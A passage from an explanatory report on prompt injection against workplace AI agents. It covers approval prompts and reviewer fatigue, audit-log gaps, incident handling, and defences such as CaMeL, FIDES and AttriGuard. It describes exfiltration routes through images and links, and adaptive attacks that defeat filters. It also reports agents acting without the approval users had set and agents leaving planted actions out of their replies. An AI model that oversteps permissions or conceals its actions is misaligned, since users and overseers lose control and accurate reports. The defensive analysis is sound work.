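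Poor detection could easily hide dozens of cases and perhaps a few hundred. Suppose that only one victim in a hundred discovers the attack and makes it public, and that victims do so independently. With 100 victims, there would be a 37% chance that none of them would go public. With 300, the chance would be about 5%. For tens of thousands of cases to stay hidden, practically every victim would have to miss the attack or keep quiet about it.

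Few victims are known, which is reasonable evidence against large criminal campaigns, since those would have hit many companies and caused visible losses. It is weak evidence against espionage, because a spy who wanted one company's acquisition papers would need only a handful of messages, could spend months finding a wording that works, and would have no reason to use the information publicly.

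## Can people catch it before or after it happens?

When an agent obeys a planted instruction, a person may still refuse the action it proposes or discover the damage early enough to limit it. Many office agents depend on the first safeguard and ask the user for approval before sending, sharing or deleting anything.

### What an approval prompt has to show

Suppose the finance manager asks her AI assistant to reconcile the supplier invoices and send only the totals to the company's outside auditor. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the assistant to copy every invoice line into a file called report.csv. The assistant then asks her to approve sending report.csv to the auditor. She knows the auditor and expects a file to be sent to him, so she has no obvious reason to refuse.

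Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use a case like this to explain why approving one step at a time can fail. Each step is permitted, but together they do what the user prohibited. To judge the request properly, the manager would need to see:

- the true recipients, meaning the actual addresses and, for a channel or shared folder, everyone who can read it
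- the full content, including what is inside an attachment and, for an edit, the old and new values
- the source of the request, meaning what she originally asked for and which emails or files led to this step

The software should take these details from its own record of the tool calls, because a manipulated agent may describe its action misleadingly. The source is the hardest detail to show, because software can list what the agent read and trace which files went into an attachment, but it can't reliably identify which sentence made the model act.

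Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, using tasks involving email, calendars, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
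| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better information clearly helped, but the last improvement could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests under both the old and new arrangements.

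These rates would not carry over to an office, where forbidden requests are rare. If one request in a thousand were forbidden and people behaved as they did with the best prompt, they would refuse about 142 legitimate requests and still have a 24% chance of approving the forbidden one. Real users would soon stop refusing so much of their own work, and would probably approve more forbidden requests as a result.

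### Actions that never reach a prompt

Some attacks give the user nothing to approve. In EchoLeak and one of the ReLeak chains, the data left when the browser loaded an image, which doesn't trigger a prompt. A false warning in an email summary doesn't involve a tool call, so it doesn't trigger a prompt either. In the ReLeak chain that used a saved file, a user who approved saving the file would have released the data without knowing it.

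Agents may also act without asking when the user expects to be asked, as Cyberhaven's agents did when they published before the user had replied. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, opened Gmail without a permission prompt, and they found no way to set permissions for that browser. Claude created an email draft without asking, although they had set that action to "Needs approval". Claude's stated reason was that it had inferred permission from their request.

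The Claude setting did not do what its name suggests. Michael and Roesner found no way to make it always ask, and the only stricter option was to block the tool. However, an unsent draft does little harm, and both products may have changed since.

### How closely people read

People who see many prompts tend to stop paying attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The best published figures come from programming. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

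The 97% figure doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the requests are probably safe. The contrast with plans is suggestive, but people may reject a plan simply to get a better program.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

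Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. The testers were also working in a test environment, so mistakes had little consequence for them. Office workers might do better, because an unfamiliar email address is easier to recognise than a dangerous computer command. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automated check.

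In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions involving email, travel and personal data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, although no attacker was involved. People who had to approve every action still allowed these seven in 96 of 238 decisions (40%).

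That figure includes a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of them allowed and many may have found helpful. Without that call, the rate falls to 32%. About a third let the assistant read private messages, and about a fifth let it post publicly that they were travelling.

### Would fewer prompts help?

A prompt with enough information takes longer to read. At the median times Hossain and colleagues measured, 50 decisions a day would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the best prompt. A company could reduce that time by asking only about the riskiest actions.

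Asking less often can even be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, though it did not test real people. The reasoning is simple. If $s$ is the share of dangerous actions that produce a prompt and $c$ is the share of those prompts the reviewer refuses, the reviewer stops a share

$$s \times c$$

of all dangerous actions. Suppose Anthropic's two rates reflect fatigue. A reviewer who sees everything and refuses 5% of dangerous requests stops 5% of dangerous actions. A fresher reviewer who sees only half of the dangerous actions but refuses 17% of those stops 8.5%. Fewer prompts are better in this example as long as they cover at least about 30% of the dangerous actions. But 8.5% is still very low, and the other half would go ahead without anyone seeing them.

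Yan's results suggest that people won't necessarily use the time saved to read more carefully. One group set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then mostly said yes when asked. The reason is unclear. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan also added some participants to this group later without random assignment.

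People who find the prompts tiresome may also turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, 105 of which involved approval. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. Some reports had both problems.

Anthropic now relies less on users to catch dangerous commands. Its automated check blocked 89% of those in the experiment. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both the check and the user would have blocked just under 90%. In October the company said it would make the mode that uses this check the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

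### Would the user notice afterwards?

A user who approves nothing in advance might still learn about an attack from the agent's reply. If the assistant reports that it updated the budget and emailed a copy to an unfamiliar address, the finance manager can act at once. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) measured how often agents that obeyed a planted instruction did not mention it in their final reply. They tested four older models on AgentDojo's 949 combinations of user task and planted goal. The table gives results for their own attack, with no defence and with a defence that checks whether each tool call serves the user's task.

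| Model | Obeyed, no defence | Share of those not mentioned | Obeyed, with the check | Share of those not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55% | 65% | 11% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 32% | 73% | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 47% | 4% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 80% | 20% | 89% |

The check prevented most of the attacks, but the user was less likely to hear about the ones it missed. A company that relies on user reports to count attacks could therefore overestimate how well such a check works.

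Lee and colleagues designed the attack so that replies would not mention it, so these shares are not typical of all injections. A different attack on Llama succeeded about as often, but the reply failed to mention the planted action in only 8% of successful runs. A language model judged whether each reply revealed the attack, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its judgements.

Users also miss visible signs of manipulation. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with manipulated agents on tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% answered yes or were unsure. A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20%. An alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious raised it only to 25%, and such an alert depends on software having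 already recognised that something is wrong.

### What the records show

If nobody notices at the time, the company has to reconstruct what happened from its records:

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's audit log | Which files and messages it opened or changed, and when | The text of the conversation, or any activity the product fails to log |
| The sent folder | The full text of each message | Messages the agent has deleted |
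| The mail server's delivery record | Senders, recipients and times, even if the sent copy is gone | The content, and data that left by another route |
| A document's version history | Earlier versions, and the account that saved each one | Why a value changed, and copies of it in other files |

According to Microsoft's documentation, an audit record for Microsoft 365 Copilot identifies the user, the application and the files, emails or other items that Copilot accessed. It can show whether Copilot read, created or modified an item. It contains IDs for the prompt and the reply but not their text, which investigators have to get from a separate store.

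None of these records is certain to reveal a leak through an image or a link. The audit log may show that Copilot opened the acquisition papers, but it would also open them to answer a legitimate question. The web request that carried the data may appear in the company's network logs, but if the vendor's servers made the request, the company has to ask the vendor for its logs.

Delegated permission also makes it hard to tell who acted. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* points out that an agent may use an access token issued in the user's name, so the log can appear to show that the user did something the agent did. CrowdStrike's *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments* adds that there is no standard way to record in a token both which agent is acting and for whom. Both companies sell products in this area, but the problem is real. If the budget's history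 shows only the finance manager's name beside the false price, she may have to prove that she didn't enter it.

### When the log itself is wrong

Copilot's audit log had a serious gap in 2025. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that when Copilot summarised a file without linking to it, the log could fail to record that Copilot had opened the file. A departing employee could have used this gap to read documents without leaving the usual trace, but files could also go unlogged by accident. Pistachio, a security training company, found the gap while testing a product that relied on the log.

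Pistachio reported the problem in July, and Microsoft scheduled a full fix for 17 August. Michael Bargury of Zenity had told Microsoft about it a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but told Pistachio it had no plans to inform customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the repaired system and found that the log now listed the files. The test can't show whether older records are complete, so a missing entry from before the fix doesn't prove that Copilot did not access a file.

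A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that four kinds of administrative change went unrecorded in August and September 2025. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users, turned off its conversation logging and published the new version, all without an audit record. Microsoft fixed the logging by October, but for two of the four kinds of change it later became unreliable, and it was still unreliable when Datadog published its findings in March 2026. Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

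Other gaps come from a product's design or how a company sets it up. MintMCP, which sells software for controlling agents, reported that Anthropic's audit logs and data exports left out all activity in Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork. Anthropic has since started to include it. Administrators can now retrieve prompts, replies and tool activity from Cowork sessions, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. But Anthropic warns in its training material that some of this is recorded only while the recording service is on, and that gaps can't be filled later. According to SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), one missing subscription can stop Microsoft Copilot's audit records from reaching the security team's monitoring system without any warning.

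### Dealing with an incident

Suppose Supplier A calls the finance manager on Monday morning to ask why the company is leaving over a price of $49 when it charges $44. She finds the false price in the budget. In her sent folder she also finds a message she didn't write, with the whole budget attached, including the comment about Daniel's departure. The company would then have to do roughly the following:

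1. Stop the agent. The security team ends its current and scheduled tasks. It keeps a copy of the planted email as evidence and removes the original from the mailbox, so that no assistant can retrieve it again. Jungco (2026), in *Public AI App Data Exposure*, likewise advises companies to preserve evidence as well as contain the risk.
2. Revoke its access. Changing the manager's password may not be enough, because a connector can hold its own access token. Old sessions matter too. Michael and Roesner found that earlier Cowork sessions kept their access to folders when someone reopened them, and they could find no way to withdraw it within the app.
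3. Find out who received what. The delivery record gives the outside address and the time. The team checks sharing lists, calendar entries and chat posts as well, and searches other mailboxes for the same planted email. It shouldn't rely on the assistant's own account of what it did.
4. Restore the documents. Version history supplies the budget as it was before the false price. Restoring that version in full would also remove every correct change made since, so someone has to compare the two and check the price against the supplier's original email.
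5. Trace the decisions. The team looks for copies of $49 or $490,000 in slides and board papers and tells everyone who used them. The audit log can help here, because it may show which other users' assistants opened the budget while it was wrong. The purchasing manager then has to find out whether the company can still withdraw from its contract with Supplier B.
6. Assess the reporting duties, starting as soon as the team suspects that personal data is involved.

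Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so companies need to check whether these changes have taken effect.

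Under European regulators' guidance, a company counts as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If the team confirms at 2 p.m. on Monday that the attachment contained the comment about Daniel, the 72-hour reporting period ends at 2 p.m. on Thursday. The company can send an initial report and add details later.

This rule would not apply to the false supplier price, because it isn't personal data. It could apply to a false figure in an employee's salary record, because the regulation covers unauthorised alteration as well as disclosure. Disclosure inside the company can count too, even if brief, as when Meta's data was accessible to unauthorised staff for almost two hours.

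The company also has to estimate how many people the breach affects. A complete audit log might show that the assistant opened only the budget, and then Daniel may be the only employee affected. Without a complete log, the company may not be able to rule out that the assistant also sent out the salary tables, and would have to consider the risk to everyone listed in them.

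## Which designs and settings limit the damage?

A company that can't reconstruct what an agent sent out has to treat everything the agent could have reached as possibly leaked. It can reduce this exposure in advance by limiting what the agent can open, where it can send things and which of its actions can be influenced by outside text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that most existing defences instead try to recognise planted text or train the model to resist it.

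### Recognising planted text

Google filters what Gemini reads in its office applications. According to a Google support page, Gemini warns the user when it finds content that may be malicious. It may leave that content out and answer from the rest, or decline to use any of the user's content. If the finance manager asks for a summary of five supplier emails, she might get a summary of four, or no summary. That is better than obeying a planted instruction, but a stranger may be able to block her summary by sending an email that triggers the filter.

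Microsoft also filters what reaches Copilot, although EchoLeak and ReLeak got past its protections. The company's researchers have studied spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can more easily tell it from the user's request. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in its December 2025 publication *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that such marking can make injection harder. Spotlighting made no useful difference in one comparison by He and colleagues. An attack that posed as a message from the user succeeded in 33% of tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and in 36% with spotlighting.

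Developers can also train the model to ignore planted instructions. One method cut the same attack's success rate on Llama 3.3, an open model, from 19% to 0.8%. But an automated attacker that kept adjusting its wording still succeeded in 25% of tests.

Filters did no better against that kind of attacker. Three filters each stopped at least 95% of fixed attacks on Gemini, but adapted attacks succeeded in 30% to 82% of tests. The attacker knew the user's task and could see how the defence reacted to each of up to 200 attempts, which someone emailing a company usually can't.

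Filters can also remove text the agent needs. When there was no attack, a trained classifier reduced the share of tasks Gemini completed from 58% to 35%, while a language model prompted to delete planted instructions reduced it only to 54%.

David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and thinks there is a good chance it will never be fully fixed. A filter is still worth having if it leaves the agent useful, but it is a poor reason to give the agent more access.

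### Removing what an attack needs

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for how much access is too much. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's trifecta but counts changes the agent makes as well as messages it sends out. It therefore covers the false price in the budget, which the trifecta does not cover, because an assistant that reads supplier mail and can open and edit the company's budget has all three properties even if it can't send anything.

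Meta works through the options for an email assistant. For the finance manager they would look roughly like this:

| What the company restricts | How | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from new suppliers |
| Private data | It works in an account without the company's files | Most of the reason for having it |
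| Communication | It writes only to approved recipients, or prepares drafts for her to send | Replies to new contacts without her involvement |

Restricting communication is probably the most practical of these in an office, but each has gaps. Someone may have taken over a trusted sender's account. A colleague on the approved list may still be the wrong person for a particular file, and drafts protect the user only if she reads them. Meta warns that users may approve actions without checking them, and says that following its rule isn't enough to prevent an agent's mistakes or false information in its answers.

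Web addresses need their own restriction, because an address can carry stolen text. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing only addresses returned by a trusted source, not ones the agent wrote. In an office, the same limit would have to cover images in answers and links in saved files, the routes used in EchoLeak and ReLeak. A read-only mail connector, such as xAI's default for Gmail, prevents the assistant from sending or deleting mail through that connector but leaves those routes open.

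The security principle behind these settings is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take there. An agent using the finance manager's credential can open the salary tables, but a price update needs only a folder of supplier mail and one spreadsheet. Narrow access also helps when the agent makes a mistake without any attacker involved, since it can't quote a salary table it can't open. However, the manager's requests change from hour to hour, and somebody has to decide what access each one needs.

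When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, according to a rule of thumb David C cites from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't edit the budget, so an agent reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. A company could therefore let one agent read outside mail without any other tools, while a second agent edits internal files and never sees the mail. This works only if the first agent passes the second something narrow, such as a supplier's name and a number, because free text can carry a planted instruction.

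### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds this separation into a single agent. It uses two models, a privileged one that plans the work and a quarantined one that reads outside text. The finance manager's request to update the budget would go through these steps:

1. The privileged model sees her request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that searches the mailbox, extracts each supplier's name and new price, enters the prices in the budget and posts a note in the team chat.
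2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It stores the emails as variables, which the privileged model never reads.
3. Where the program needs to understand an email, the quarantined model reads it and returns the name and price. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, calls these tags "Sources" and "Readers".
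5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's rules and allows or refuses the call.

An emailed instruction to send out the acquisition papers would reach only the quarantined model. The program has no step that opens those papers, and no email can add one. However, outside text can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026).

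The tags are meant to stop attacks that stay within the plan. Suppose the program has to email a table to an address it finds in a supplier's message, and an attacker has substituted another address. The call is part of the plan, but the interpreter refuses it because the new recipient isn't allowed to read the table. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a changed recipient address or file name as examples of what these checks can stop.

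In the tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL stopped every fixed attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 38% of tasks when there was no attack, 20 percentage points fewer than the undefended agent, and it needed more than ten times as much input text. Under the attack that posed as the user, however, CaMeL completed 42% of tasks and the undefended agent 33%. How much usefulness a company loses by using CaMeL therefore depends partly on how often the company is attacked.

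CaMeL works least well when the next step depends on the content of a message. For example, the instruction "Deal with the supplier requests" contains almost no information the privileged model can use to decide which program to write.

### FIDES: restrictions that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues describe, lets the planning model open outside text but restricts what it may do afterwards. This is a form of information-flow control. Every piece of data has a label with two parts. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several sources is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If the budget is open to the finance manager, purchasing and operations, but a comment in it is only for her and human resources (HR), then the readers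 of a note that draws on both are

$$\{\text{manager},\text{purchasing},\text{operations}\}\cap\{\text{manager},\text{HR}\}=\{\text{manager}\}$$

Two rules use these labels. The first permits a call if the model decided on it before any untrusted text entered its context. The second permits a call that sends data if every recipient is allowed to read that data. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), actions with consequences, such as changing a file, must satisfy the first rule, while calls that send data can satisfy either one.

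Suppose the manager does ask her assistant to deal with this week's supplier requests:

1. Her request is trusted, so the context starts as trusted.
2. The assistant searches the mailbox. The software puts the untrusted text of each email into a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can't act without knowing what one supplier wants, so it opens that email. Its context is now untrusted.
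4. The email contains a planted instruction. The model opens the acquisition papers, which the rules allow because reading has no outside effect, and then proposes emailing them to the attacker.
5. The software checks the call before running it. The model decided on it after reading untrusted text, and the recipient isn't among the papers' readers. The call fails both rules, so the software blocks it and tells the model.

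Other calls would have different results:

| Proposed call | Decided before reading outside text? | May every recipient read the data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the acquisition papers to the attacker | No | No | Blocked |
| Send the unchanged budget file to purchasing | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Change a price in the budget | No | Does not apply | Blocked |
| Post the HR comment in the team chat | Yes | No | Allowed |

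The last row shows a weakness in allowing an action that meets either rule. *Flowsh* (2026) explains that this combination lets data go to unauthorised readers as long as no attacker could have influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues say that such a disclosure can be assumed to be intentional. That is reasonable for a careful person, but Cyberhaven's agents published confidential files even though nobody had manipulated the agents.

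FIDES can also extract information from an email without letting its full text into the planning model's context. It asks a quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the email requests a meeting. A yes or no carries one bit of information, too little for an instruction, so a company may decide to let the agent act on it. The agent could still get a wrong answer, and Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their main tests.

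On AgentDojo, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. With the rules in force they did not succeed against FIDES at all. The ordinary agent was equally safe under the same rules, but both designs lost tasks:

| Tasks completed, no attack | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
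| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Many of the lost banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so part of the loss should shrink as models improve.

The zero depends on the labels being right. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know in advance where an attacker will put text. If it labels a shared folder as trusted and a contractor can write to that folder, the rules won't protect anything that depends on it.

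They also left out some cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks but that their own rules permitted, such as a Slack message without a web address, sent after the agent had read untrusted text. Such a message may leak nothing, but it could still deceive a colleague.

### Fewer interruptions

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests made these designs look worse than they are. In those tests, a task failed if a rule blocked one of its steps, but an undefended agent got credit for steps that a real product would have asked its user to approve. A fairer measure is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ requests for approval. At $k=0$ the agent works alone, and with no limit on $k$ a person may approve any step the rules would block.

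The Prudentia agent is built on FIDES and tries to plan around the rules, for example by not opening an email until it has to. Without any approvals, it completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES. Overall, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten prompts. But if the user endorses the email without noticing a planted eleventh item, the rules will treat that item as trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues didn't test this risk, because they counted approvals on harmless tasks and assumed that people would grant them.

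### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL that matters for companies with several agents. In their test, CaMeL protected each agent separately. They planted an instruction in a database that held job applicants' details, then asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. A second agent fetched the details from the database, and a third sent the message.

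The first two agents kept to their plans. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. That agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Separate protection stopped nearly all the benchmark's attacks, but an attacker who knows about the gap can still get through. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

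The researchers ran CaMeL without rules about who may read which data, so these figures measure only whether outside text could change the agents' plans.

### Checking what caused an action

AttriGuard, which He and colleagues published in March 2026, leaves the agent free to read outside text and tests each tool call before it runs. The test is whether the agent would still make the call if the outside text had less power to give orders. Suppose the finance manager's assistant has read the five supplier emails and proposes sending the budget to an outside address:

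1. The software holds the call back.
2. Another model rewrites the emails. It turns anything that looks like computer code into ordinary sentences and turns commands into reports. An order to send a report, for example, becomes a remark that the email asks for one to be sent.
3. The assistant chooses its next action again, with the same request and the same record of earlier actions but with the rewritten emails.
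4. If it proposes an equivalent call, the original one runs. Otherwise the software blocks the call and tells the assistant to continue with the user's task.

Two calls count as equivalent if they use the same tool with the same details. If only the details differ, another model checks whether the call still fits the user's request.

He and colleagues define the quantity they would ideally measure as the control effect of the outside text on a call $c$:

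$$\mathrm{CE}_t(c)=\log p_t(c)-\log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

$p_t(c)$ is the probability that the agent makes the call in its actual context, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability when outside text can supply facts but can't steer the agent. If the probability of sending the budget is 60% in the actual context and 1% without steering, the control effect is about 4.1, using natural logarithms. A budget update that the manager requested should be about equally likely in both cases, so its control effect should be near zero. Commercial models don't provide access to these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the agent a second time instead.

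It stopped all the fixed attacks in the main tests. The attacker that adapted its wording succeeded in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini and 6 of 61 with Llama. Raising the attacker's limit on Gemini from 200 to 500 attempts produced no further successes. The sample is small, so the true success rate on Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%, which is still well below the rates for the filters.

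Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker presented the site as a source of further information, and an agent might reasonably have looked there anyway. The method is therefore limited when the attacker's goal resembles a sensible step in the user's task, because the attacker doesn't have to give an order.

AttriGuard had moderate drawbacks. Tasks with Gemini took an average of 32 seconds with AttriGuard, 11 without it and 165 with CaMeL. Llama completed 54% of tasks with AttriGuard and 60% without it, while Gemini completed more with it. That gain may have little to do with security, since the researchers also told the protected agent to issue independent tool calls together.

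These tests excluded cases where the user had let outside content decide what the agent should do, and attacks that change only what the agent writes to its user. AttriGuard checks only tool calls, so it would not catch a false warning in an email summary.

### Sensitivity labels and data loss prevention

Many companies already label documents and emails, for example as "Confidential". Data loss prevention software enforces rules based on these labels or on recognisable content such as card numbers. It can stop an employee from emailing a labelled file outside the company and keep labelled material away from an assistant.

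This protection also depends on the product applying the rule. In early 2026 a fault let Microsoft 365 Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential in users' own Drafts and Sent Items folders, although customers had set rules to prevent it. Microsoft said nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That makes the fault less serious than a leak, but the rule was supposed to keep the text out of Copilot's context, where Copilot could repeat it in a summary by mistake or use it when following a planted instruction.

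Labels work best when someone tries to send a whole file, since an agent's summary of it may carry no label. FIDES passes labels on to whatever the agent derives from the data, but the restrictions then accumulate. An assistant that has read a lot of material during a session may end up with a context that only its user is allowed to see, and be unable to write to anyone else without approval. This is one reason FIDES keeps material in variables until the planning model needs it.

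A single label for a whole document is also too coarse for cases like the comment about Daniel. FIDES can label individual fields, so it could label the comment separately from the rest of the budget, but someone would still have to record who may read the comment.

### When no data has to leave the company

Blocking outside recipients and unfamiliar web addresses does not stop an agent from sending a message to the wrong colleague or putting a false figure in a budget. Both can do harm without anything entering or leaving the company's systems.

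The most useful rule for keeping data from the wrong audience is to check that everyone receiving a message may read its sources, even when the user requested the message. Costa and colleagues allow for this stricter version, in which a call that sends data must satisfy both of their rules. It would stop the assistant from posting the HR comment in the team chat, which FIDES would allow under the looser version. It would also block some everyday messages, such as one giving a total that the manager is entitled to announce but that comes from a restricted spreadsheet. A company could require her to confirm such messages, with the recipients and the restricted source shown together.

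Such a rule doesn't account for whether someone allowed to see the information needs it. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, agents overshared most with superiors, who may well have access to the files. In those cases, it helps more to limit what the agent retrieves for each task and to let the user edit a draft.

Preventing an attacker from altering documents requires rules about who can influence the values entered in them. CaMeL would keep a planted email from adding a step to the budget update, but the quarantined model could still return $49 as Supplier A's price, and the program would enter it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with summaries, where an email can instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary. Under a stricter rule that required the value to be trusted, the assistant could not enter a price from a supplier's email until someone had confirmed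 it. The manager would then have to check the figures herself, which is work she had hoped to delegate.

AttriGuard might not help with the price either. If the planted text presents $49 as a fact, the rewritten email still contains that price, so the agent is likely to propose the same edit both times.

Labels could at least show where a figure came from. Costa and colleagues describe labels that list everyone who may have contributed to a piece of data, with derived data keeping the names of all contributors. The $490,000 in the budget and the $490,000 on the operations slide would both trace back to the same outside email, showing that they aren't independent sources. Every application would have to preserve the label, even when someone copies a number by hand.

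Until then, a company can have the agent propose edits as tracked changes and compare new prices with the purchasing system before accepting them. That comparison would also catch the agent's own errors, which the rules about outside text are not designed to find.

### Matching defences to harms

| Harm | Filters and training | Fewer capabilities | Rules on data flow | Checking the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
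| Leak caused by planted text | Stop many known attacks | Strong if every exit route is covered | Strong if labels are right | Strong for tool calls, but not for images in answers |
| Wrong audience through the agent's own error | No help | Narrow access and drafts help | Help if recipients are checked on every message | Little help |
| False message to a colleague | Stop many known attacks | Drafts help if the user reads them | Help only if outside text may not trigger messages | Helps if the user didn't request a message |
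| False figure in a document | Miss figures stated as plain facts | Read-only access prevents it, tracked changes expose it | Help only if the value must be trusted | May miss figures stated as plain facts |

Official guidance mostly favours limits on what the agent can do. David C recommends constraining a system's actions with fixed safeguards outside the model, rather than relying on keeping malicious text out. He also advises logging enough to spot failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. He writes that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

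In May 2026 cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), one of the agencies, summarises the advice as introducing agents in stages, limiting them to low-risk tasks, strictly controlling their privileges, and maintaining continuous monitoring and human oversight. The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models had acted without authorisation. The interim advice recommends sandboxing and tightly controlled access, and will be replaced by formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

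OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection likewise recommends least privilege, human approval for high-risk actions, filtering, and clear marking of outside content. The US standards agency NIST is less far along. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases for adapting the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI, but the only detailed outline there, from January 2026, covers predictive AI.

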